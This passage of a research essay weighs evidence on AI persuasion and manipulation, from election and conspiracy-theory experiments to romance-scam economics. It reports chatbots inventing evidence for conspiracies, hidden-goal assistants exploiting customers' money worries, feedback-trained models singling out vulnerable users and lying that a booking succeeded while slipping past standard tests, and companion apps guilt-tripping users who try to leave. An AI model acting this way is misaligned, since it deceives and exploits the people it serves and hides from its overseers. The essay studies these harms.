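Other results were larger. Across this study and the one in *Science*, chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The most likely reason for the small American effect is that voters had already heard most of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain, where the AI had a smaller advantage over human persuaders among participants who knew more about the issue.

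Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the voter experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in real politics. They could well be larger if people did not expect the attempt. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. Learning that the persuader is a machine seems to matter much less. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

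### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Reasonable people differ about policies and candidates, whereas the spirals involved beliefs that were plainly false. The closest experiments to this are those on conspiracy theories.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. Belief hardly changed in the comparison group, who discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. This left open whether the chatbot changed people's minds because it was arguing for the truth or because it could persuade them regardless of what was true.

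Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, settled much of that question by having a chatbot argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The experiments had no untreated group because earlier work had found so little change in people who talked about something else.

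A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, was about as persuasive as the version without them in both directions. Three newer models that were allowed to invent evidence raised belief by more: Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

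One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied fabricated evidence for it. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% confident and was writing about the need to stand up to people in power. After the false claims were corrected in a second conversation, the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

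That case was unusually large, but it ended in a typical way. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, a correction cut belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving people more sceptical than they had been at the start. Because they gave way to correction, these beliefs were more like Allan Brooks's than a fixed delusion. But the researchers, who were obliged to undo the harm, corrected people straight away, so we don't know how well such a belief would hold up after a month unchallenged.

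Other findings favour the sceptics more clearly. The false arguments mostly produced small shifts. Only 7% of participants moved 40 points or more towards a theory, while 16% moved that far away from one. Participants were also reluctant to share their new beliefs publicly. The share who said they would post in favour of the theory rose by 4 to 9 percentage points after talking to Claude, Grok or Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

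Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of the theories to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11. Some of the difference arose because the model occasionally argued against the theories under this instruction, instead of for them. The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements arranged to mislead, each of which would pass a fact-check on its own.

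The researchers estimated how much a person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether the AI argued for or against it. The difference was 39.1 points in the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 points in the least movable quarter. If only a separate group of people were susceptible, the difference would be near zero for most participants, and even 17.5 points is well above that. People who trusted AI more moved further, but frequent users of AI moved less.

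### Does manipulation work better than argument?

The chatbots in these studies persuaded people mainly by arguing, even if the arguments were dishonest. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the techniques people usually call manipulation would add anything. In the study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made a decision about public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

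Akbulut and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Another talked to the same model with the same goal but with instructions not to deceive. The comparison group turned over cards containing one-sided arguments. Because this group also read something persuasive, the results measure what a conversation adds to reading. The researchers report them as odds ratios, which compare how likely an outcome is in two groups, so they can't be converted into points on a scale of agreement.

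In the policy experiments, an AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Participants changed their minds less when a model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

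Conversation had its strongest effects on investment decisions, where participants were also more willing to stake part of a real bonus. Its effects were weakest on health, where the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. The manipulative instructions helped with a few outcomes, such as reversing people's choice of supplement, but overall they added little beyond the effect of giving the model a goal.

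That fits the sceptics' point that the famous tricks of influence are weak, but it is less reassuring than they might hope. If chatbots persuade mostly through ordinary argument, they can be effective without saying anything that a filter for manipulative language would catch. The techniques may also have been the wrong ones for a brief chat with a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health, the settings that most resemble the spirals.

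### What is left afterwards

The DeepMind study could not measure lasting effects because participants learned the truth as soon as they had finished. Several other teams followed up with their participants later.

| Study | What it measured | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Support for lower college fees | 5 weeks | About 40% (13 points to 5) |
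| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement on UK policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Preference between candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% (12.9 points to 1.9) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Gifts to charity | 4.5 months | None that was detectable |

The figure for candidate preference comes from the *Peer Review File* for the Nature article. The first three rows agree surprisingly well, given that they involve different countries, models and questions. Roughly 60% of the effect is gone in a month.

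The rest seems to fade more slowly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their British participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect was still 1.9 points. They would have found nothing if people had gone on losing 60% of it every month. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although opinions formed in response to so many claims might have been expected to fade especially easily.

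The remaining effect of 1.9 points is tiny, but it came from a single conversation, and a real persuader would have no reason to stop at one. Suppose a chatbot talks to someone every week, each conversation adds 9 points, and a fifth of the accumulated effect fades between conversations. About 40% of any one conversation's effect would then remain after a month, and the total would level off at around 45 points.

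The 45-point figure is not believable, because later conversations would repeat earlier arguments and people would get bored or suspicious. The weekly conversations that Carrillo and colleagues arranged in Italy barely moved most convictions, though their design encouraged reflection. By contrast, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts in voting preferences. In one of its experiments, a simulated voice assistant gave slanted answers to questions about two Australian candidates. The 45 points are useful only as a reminder that conversations with small, fading effects could still add up to a large one, and that experiments on instructed persuasion have mostly measured the small effects.

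### The price of a persuaded voter

Campaign field experiments are a harder test of persuasion than surveys, because voters in them have not agreed to pay attention. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 such experiments from American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2020, across 59 randomized experiments, that political advertisements had small effects even when people did watch them, regardless of the message, the sender or the viewer.

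An important exception is a 2016 study in which Broockman and Kalla showed that a doorstep conversation with a canvasser could durably reduce prejudice against transgender people. Conversation can therefore change attitudes outside a survey, provided that people agree to talk.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's social media platforms inviting people to chat, first for nothing and then for $1, and priced the same conversation on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They assumed that every 100 conversations would win over five people, because support for the lower college fees was still up by 5 points after five weeks. For comparison, they priced YouTube video advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

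| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but that result depends on the assumption that distraction in the real world would weaken the human video's effect and not the chatbot's. In the survey experiment, the video's effect was also 5 points after five weeks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of that would survive with distracted viewers. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that people who arrived through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific.

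With the experts' median instead, persuading one voter through advertising costs about $7. Applying the same discount to the chatbot raises its cost per persuaded voter from $48 to about $340. Newer models would lower that somewhat, since they are more persuasive than the Claude versions in the 2025 study, but they would have to be many times more persuasive to match the cost of advertising. A "persuaded voter" here is also only someone who has changed their mind about college fees, which is far from changing their vote.

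It was also hard to get people to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, fewer than one in 100. Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot would persuade about 57,000 voters if the advertisement were shown to 130 million American adults. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods.

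That conclusion holds for an outsider who has to recruit an audience. Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, or $1 per persuaded voter on the same assumptions. Nearly all the remaining money went to recruiting people, which a company doesn't have to do if people already consult its chatbot every day. The objection that nobody will sit through a political argument with a machine is also weaker when users bring up politics themselves.

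Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The experiments here do not measure how these conversations affect actual votes, and past field experiments give good reason to expect an effect much smaller than 13 points.

### Fourteen minutes and 300 hours

Allan Brooks spent as much time with ChatGPT in three weeks as nearly 1,300 participants in the British debating experiments, combined, spent with their partners. But the experiments and the delusional spirals may differ in more than length, so a persuader might not be able to produce a spiral just by talking to someone for longer.

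The experiments differ from Brooks's spiral in more than length. Their participants were attentive and were paid to discuss questions that most of them had seldom thought about. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first set of issues partly because opinion on them was moderate, and Costello and colleagues asked for theories that people were unsure about. Someone who moves from 45 to 58 on a policy question keeps the same friends and the same picture of the world. Brooks kept talking without being paid, and his spiral changed his whole picture of the world.

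The methods of persuasion differ as well. The experimental chatbots persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and instructions that relied on rapport did badly. But hardly any rapport can develop in ten minutes, so these results don't show that rapport fails to persuade. Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective, and that AI may not outdo a persuader whom people already know and trust. This limit mostly protects people at present, because the trusted party is usually a friend or a doctor, but it would not protect someone whose most trusted confidant was the chatbot.

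The chatbots in the experiments, unlike those in the spirals, had to bring people to a position that somebody else had assigned. They succeeded, so chatbots can steer people to some extent. But the assigned positions were mainstream policies, known candidates and conspiracy theories that participants already half believed. None of the chatbots had to create a strange belief from nothing or keep a person convinced for weeks.

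The experiments support the fear of mass manipulation better than the delusional spirals do. They show that AI can persuade ordinary people, and they used random assignment, unselected volunteers and a target belief fixed in advance. AI also persuades better than professionals, and people are bad at noticing when it lies. But the experiments don't show that anyone has produced a lasting conviction this way, let alone in a whole population. The spirals did involve deep conviction, but in people who may have been unusual.

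It is not hard to talk healthy adults into beliefs they were not already inclined to hold, at least for an afternoon. Sceptics can still point to the fading of these effects, the ease of correcting them, people's reluctance to post and the field experiments. But the fading was seen in people who had no further contact with the persuader, so the effects may last longer when contact continues.

Neither body of evidence covers weeks of deliberate persuasion by a chatbot that the user has grown close to. Researchers could test this harmlessly by giving volunteers a friendly chatbot with a memory for two months, secretly assigning it one of two equally respectable charities to favour, and telling everyone afterwards what it had been doing. Six months later, they could give each volunteer some money to donate and see which charity gets it.

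## How a purposeful persuader differs from an accidental one

A chatbot that happens to flatter someone into a delusion could send many of the same messages as one that is trying to change someone's mind. But a goal-directed persuader has chosen the belief, and often the person, before the conversation starts, while nobody has chosen the belief that a delusional spiral leads to.

| | Delusional spiral | Goal-directed persuader |
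|---|---|---|
| Who picks the person | Nobody; users who keep talking select themselves | The persuader, which can drop people who resist |
| Where the belief comes from | Mostly the user's own hopes and fears | The persuader |
| Plan across conversations | None, though the story may carry over | Can run for weeks or months |
| Evidence | Made up inside the chat as it goes along | Can be prepared in advance and spread over several channels |
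| Concealment | No aim to hide | Aim usually hidden |
| Ending | Whatever the user decides to do | An action chosen beforehand |

### Whose ideas they are

Spirals tend to start with something the user already cares about. Nine of the 19 Stanford users developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Another user wrote at length as a prophet who would unite the world's religions, and tried to found a church. Moore and colleagues often saw the chatbot rephrase a user's idea, extend it and declare it important. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might stop it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

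In the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbots wrote most of the delusional messages. But much of what they wrote elaborated on a hope or fear the user had brought to the conversation, so the user had little reason to object. A persuader trying to spread one particular belief lacks this advantage with anyone who isn't already inclined towards it.

Users also kept the story going from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation, revising it as they went. Others used coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. A purposeful persuader would want to carry the story between conversations itself, which is easier for a chatbot with memory.

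OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations in April 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm. In most of the 86 that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Memory may have contributed, but the sycophantic update to GPT-4o also came out that April, and more people were using chatbots anyway, so we can't tell from the timing which of these mattered.

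### What a plan looks like

Criminals who run romance scams already do everything in the persuader's column, mostly with human labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. The workers contact large numbers of strangers and pursue those who have money and seem lonely or trusting. They drop anyone who rarely replies or keeps raising doubts. They then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance. Once the target trusts them, senior staff take over and lead the target to a fake investment site that displays invented profits.

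The scammers choose the victim, follow a plan for months, back up the conversation with a website and end by collecting a payment. They also avoid much resistance by talking only to people who offer little. But the scam still works with the victim's wishes for companionship and easy money. A purposeful persuader can use flattery too, as long as it finds a point where the victim's wishes and its own goal lead to the same action, which is much easier for some goals than for others.

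### The lower bound in numbers

People who treat the spirals as a lower bound overlook that a system with a purpose might be able to do less than one without. A hypothetical calculation shows why, though none of its figures comes from a real persuader.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 chatbot users develops a delusion, which is 100,000 people among a billion users. If 1% of them happen to develop the belief that a persuader wants, and 10% of those act on it, then 1,000 people hold the belief and 100 act on it, or 1 user in 10 million. The rate at which users accidentally develop any delusion is therefore not a lower bound on the rate at which a persuader could induce a chosen one.

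A purposeful persuader could raise every factor by looking for susceptible people, steering them towards the belief it wants them to hold and then asking them to act. The table adds two hypothetical cases to the accidental one.

| Hypothetical case | Develop a delusion | Have the wanted belief | Act on it | People in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| A purpose raises every factor | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 150,000 |
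| A purpose meets strong resistance | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 10% | 100 |

One objection to that reply is that a persuader that raises the share of wanted beliefs may also lower the number of people who become deluded at all. Users put up little resistance in an accidental spiral because the chatbot follows their lead, but they may argue, get bored or leave if it steers them somewhere else. The last row allows for this by assuming that steering drives away 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise have developed a delusion. Even then, as many people end up with a wanted belief as in the accidental case.

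So a purposeful persuader would almost certainly instill a particular belief in more people than an accidental one would. But 100 people in a billion is very few, and nobody has measured whether a purposeful persuader would convince slightly more than that or 1,000 times as many.

The 1% also depends on how specific the aim is. A government that wants people to believe a certain general is a traitor can use hardly any of the accidental delusions. Someone who only wants users to keep paying for a subscription can use nearly all of them, because a man who thinks he is a prophet and a woman who thinks her chatbot loves her will both keep paying. For an aim that broad, the accidental rate is close to a real lower bound. The spirals are therefore better evidence about the danger from companies and swindlers than about political conversion.

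### Training that finds vulnerable users

A system can also end up with targets that nobody chose. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small language models that had already had safety training and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Each round of training made well-rated kinds of reply more likely.

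Within a few rounds the models learned harmful ways to win approval. A therapy chatbot encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. A booking assistant whose software had failed told users it had booked their tickets.

The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from the background information it received and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the information did not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful encouragement.

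Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about tickets, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves, so it isn't evidence of how many real people would reward such replies. The models were small even for 2024. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two, so the experiment showed nothing like a plan that lasts for weeks. The models learned to get good ratings, which is very different from learning to instil a belief.

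Even so, the result complicates the sceptics' argument. They point out that most of the people harmed by chatbots were already vulnerable, and conclude that the cause lies mainly in the person. But a model that had learned to treat vulnerable people worse than everyone else would produce the same pattern. Nobody has shown that this happened with ChatGPT. Checking would require comparing its replies to vulnerable users with its replies to ordinary users who said similar things, and the Stanford logs include no ordinary users.

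### A goal the user cannot see

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering someone towards an objective they don't know about. By that definition, a delusional spiral is not manipulation, because the chatbot has no objective to hide beyond pleasing the user. But a business that puts a chatbot on its website can easily give it a hidden objective.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they first checked which of two options a model recommended without instructions, then told it to get the customer to take the other. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, for example about whether money was extremely tight or not an issue.

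In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it told the customer to take it "considering how tight things are right now".

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed their assigned option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who had plenty. For anxious customers, the extra increase was 6.7 points. The exception among the 15 was GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the assigned option in no more than 2.1% of its replies. Developers can evidently build a model that rarely does this, but a persuader would choose a different one.

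When the instructions told the open models to sound neutral and keep the goal secret, they pushed it in 26.2% of replies, down from 54.1%, but the goal was hard to detect. Two people read 50 of these replies and judged whether a business was behind the push. They were right 56% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection software did little better until the researchers trained it on examples with hidden goals. Before that training, it could recognize that a reply exploited the customer's situation, but not on whose behalf.

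These results concern single replies to invented customers, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether anybody would follow the advice. Akbulut and colleagues found that more frequent manipulation does not necessarily succeed more often. As evidence of the effect on people, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants would pick the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

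### From belief to action

A purposeful persuader usually wants people to do something. Delusional spirals also lead people to act, as when Allan Brooks wrote to the National Security Agency, but nobody had wanted him to do that.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that a chatbot influenced shoppers' choices much more when it was trying to persuade them. When the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of participants chose one, about the same as with an ordinary search page. When it actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Participants persuaded by the chatbot were as willing to keep the product, rather than take cash, as those who had chosen for themselves.

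These participants had come to pick a product, though, so the chatbot only had to influence which one. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people. Some acted as advisers, and the rest decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, one of the human advisers or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. In the British experiment, Claude did raise people's gifts to Save the Children, perhaps because it was asking for donations, while these advisers were only there to advise. The sums, charities and designs also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

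The experiment closest to a long deception is a week-long trial that Gressel and colleagues ran after their interviews. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages every day with two partners, believing both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had a daily agenda and summaries of what the participant had said on earlier days. Both partners followed agendas based on scammers' playbooks but kept to friendship, and on the last day both asked the participant to install a harmless app.

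The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also felt more emotional trust in the AI and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another said its company was "almost addictive". A few suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all accepted its denials or excuses.

The percentages represent only ten participants against four. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which may have been easier to sell. The human partners were doing this as part of their normal jobs and lacked a real scammer's experience or desperation, so the trial doesn't show that AI is better than criminals at this kind of persuasion. Installing a free app is also very different from handing over one's savings.

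The study does show a way around some of the resistance to steering. The AI was pleasant for six days and asked for something only on the seventh, so participants had little to resist until then, but over half of them still said no.

Criminals use AI for only part of the work of a scam. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that their operations used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft messages, but none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and that the bosses wanted experienced people to handle the money.

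### Friends and second opinions

When someone is being drawn into a false belief, friends and relatives may object. This protection is already weak against chatbots that aren't designed to undermine it. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 56.8% mentioned social isolation and 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship. Some of these people were probably isolated beforehand, since companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot. But *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists cases in which the chatbot itself recommended isolation. In one, it told a man who had come to believe the world was a simulation to cut all his social ties. In another, it encouraged a user with bipolar disorder to cut off people who were trying to help.

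A purposeful persuader could answer a friend's objections before the friend raised them. ChatGPT did something like this by accident when it told Brooks that experts were silent because his findings were so serious. After that, silence from other experts would seem to confirm his belief.

Turning someone against their friends is conspicuous and tends to alarm the friends. A persuader that wanted to stay hidden might do better to leave the friendships alone, but then the friends could go on disagreeing with its claims. This would protect people whose friends have different sources of information, though it wouldn't help much if the friends consult the same chatbot.

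A second chatbot can also help, as Gemini helped Brooks when he told it the whole story from the beginning. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues is encouraging here because it kept only decisions on which a model without a hidden goal recommended the same option at least 80% of the time. Of the combinations of model and decision, 96% passed. A customer who asked the same model the same question elsewhere would therefore usually have got the opposite advice, but the customer had no reason to ask.

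Checking with a second chatbot works only if it is independent of the first. The check fails if one company has given both chatbots the same aim, or if the user passes on a summary that the first chatbot wrote. People who discuss delusional spirals online often recommend presenting the idea as a stranger's, so that the second chatbot won't flatter the user. That is sensible advice against sycophancy, but it wouldn't help if both chatbots had the same hidden goal.

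Another suggestion from these discussions is to imagine that your adviser wanted you to hold your new belief, and to ask whether that would explain how you came to hold it. This is more useful against a deliberate persuader, because an accidental one has no aim to discover. A purpose can also make a persuader easier for investigators to catch. If a chatbot gave a million people the same surprising belief, anyone who could compare their conversations would see the pattern, whereas an accidental spiral can pass for one person's eccentricity. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained would seem harmless unless the comparison included the 2% of users they treated differently.

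### Leaving the conversation

A user's simplest protection is to stop talking to the chatbot. Most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation disappears within a month, and the chatbot can't renew it if the user doesn't come back.

Some chatbots already discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to hold 200 short conversations with each of six companion apps, ending each conversation with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies discouraged the user from leaving, for example by provoking guilt or curiosity, or by pretending to grab the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this. The companies make money when people stay longer, but the audit can't show whether anyone intended such replies, so they fall somewhere between accidental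 and purposeful persuasion.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the same replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a neutral goodbye, participants stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Participants stayed out of curiosity and, when the replies were more forceful, out of anger. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

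A minute and a half is a short time to stay, and these participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have been in any hurry. A follow-up in which 1,137 people read one of these exchanges is more informative about resistance. Readers rated their likelihood of giving up the app from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after a needy reply and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user. After the hint that there was more to say, it was 43, about the same as after a neutral goodbye, although readers recognized the hint as somewhat manipulative.

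So people do push back when a chatbot works against their wishes, but only if the pressure is unpleasant. Mild pressure that appealed to curiosity kept them longest and did the app no harm. This weakens the argument that resistance would defeat a persuader, at least when the request is as small as another minute of someone's time.

People attached to a chatbot find it harder to stop using it than paid volunteers do. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collects accounts from users who tried to quit. Some succeeded by deleting the app or their account, while others said this was difficult and didn't work. Some replaced the chatbot with real relationships, which are also what a person in a delusional spiral most needs.

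In the delusional spirals, users started the conversations, as Brooks did with his question about pi, and the chatbot sent nothing more once they stopped writing. The personal agents that companies launched in 2026 can message users first. This is useful when a flight has been cancelled, but it would also let a persuader choose when to make contact and return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation had faded.

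The agent that Gressel and colleagues built had a simple way of trying to restart a conversation. After a long silence, a language model judged whether the participant seemed open to talking more, and if so the agent sent a friendly message. But the participants had agreed to talk every day for a week, so the trial can't show whether such a message would bring back someone who had decided to leave.

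## Whether a manipulator needs many people

Sceptics about mass manipulation find it reassuring that few people fall into delusional spirals. How reassuring this is depends on how many people a manipulator needs. A swindler can live well on a few victims a year, and a foreign intelligence service may want to manipulate only one official.

People use "mass manipulation" for at least three dangers. Many people could become deeply deluded, many people's beliefs could shift slightly in the same direction, or a few people in important positions could come to believe something disastrous. The spirals are better evidence about some of these dangers than others.

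### Many deluded, many nudged, or a few who matter

The spirals are most directly relevant to the risk of mass delusion, and they are mostly evidence against it. Scott Alexander's looser estimate of one case per 10,000 people a year comes to 100,000 people among a billion users. That would be a serious public health problem, but the cases would be thinly spread. These people would also be hard to unite in a movement if each believed that they alone were the prophet, because they would not follow anyone else.

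Swinging an election requires far smaller changes in far more people. If one side leads by one percentage point, the lead disappears if one voter in 200 switches sides. That is 50 times the share of people in Alexander's estimate, but none of them has to believe anything strange. The persuasion experiments are therefore the relevant evidence, and the rarity of delusions doesn't show that elections are safe.

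A manipulator needs few people if they hold important positions. Allan Brooks wrote to the National Security Agency about his supposed discovery, and his delusion would have been a much bigger problem if he had worked there. But nobody had targeted him, so his case does not show that a manipulator could choose which official to deceive.

An official can also do damage without being deluded. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on them even when they knew they were wrong. It also cites a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An officer who was overconfident and rarely checked a model's answers would be easy to mislead, and colleagues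 would notice nothing odd.

### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

In the Nigerian prince scam, a stranger emails people offering a share of a fortune if they first pay some fees. Most people find the story comical. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley asked why the scammers don't tell a more believable one.

Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but the conversation with each person who replies takes work, and the scammer wastes that work on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compares the scammer's problem to that of a detection system that raises too many false alarms. The scammer's false alarms are the people who take up time and pay nothing.

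The calculation needs three quantities. Let *d* be the share of people who are susceptible, *t* the share of susceptible people that a screen catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. If every susceptible person whom the scammer pursues eventually pays, the success rate per person pursued is:

*dt* / (*dt* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is susceptible, and that the screen catches half of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, 100 are susceptible, and the scammer finds 50 of them. He also pursues 9,999 people who will never pay, which makes about 200 pursuits for each success. If each pursuit costs $1,000 in labour, a success costs about $200,000, which is more than almost any victim would pay. Reducing the cost of a pursuit to $1 lowers the cost of a success to about $200, which a great many victims would cover.

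The next table keeps the same hypothetical population but changes the screen.

| Screen | Susceptible people caught | Others wrongly flagged | People pursued per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 50% | 1% | 201 |
| One that misses no susceptible person | 100% | 1% | 101 |
| One with a tenth of the false alarms | 50% | 0.1% | 21 |
| A far-fetched story | 20% | 0.05% | 26 |

Finding every susceptible person only halves the work, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth reduces it almost tenfold. A ridiculous story can therefore be profitable because it gets rid of nearly everyone who would have wasted the scammer's time, even though it also loses most of the people who might have fallen for a better one. *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria*, a forum post that reproduces Herley's summary, says that the most promising marks "self-select".

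A delusional spiral filters people in much the same way, because anyone who laughs at the chatbot's flattery soon leaves, and the screening takes up the time of those who stay.

Herley's analysis also partly supports the sceptics. When victims become ten times rarer, the number an attacker finds can fall a thousandfold, because the attacker has to screen targets so strictly that most susceptible people are excluded too. Beginners face a further problem, because they need many victims to learn how to recognise one. Rarity therefore protects people as long as pursuing them is expensive.

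Susceptible people are not necessarily stupid. The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, cites research by Ottenheimer in which the victims of these emails were mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. This conflicts with Herley's remark that the story repels all but the most gullible, but it does not affect the arithmetic, which only requires that susceptible people reply more often than others. The research also suggests that people in important jobs are not too clever to be at risk.

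### When a conversation costs a dollar

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argued that language models would remove scammers' main expense, the work that follows a reply. They dismissed the popular experiment of testing whether ChatGPT writes better scam emails than people do, because scammers already get enough replies and are limited by the work of following up. With a language model doing that work, one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, at any hour and in any language.

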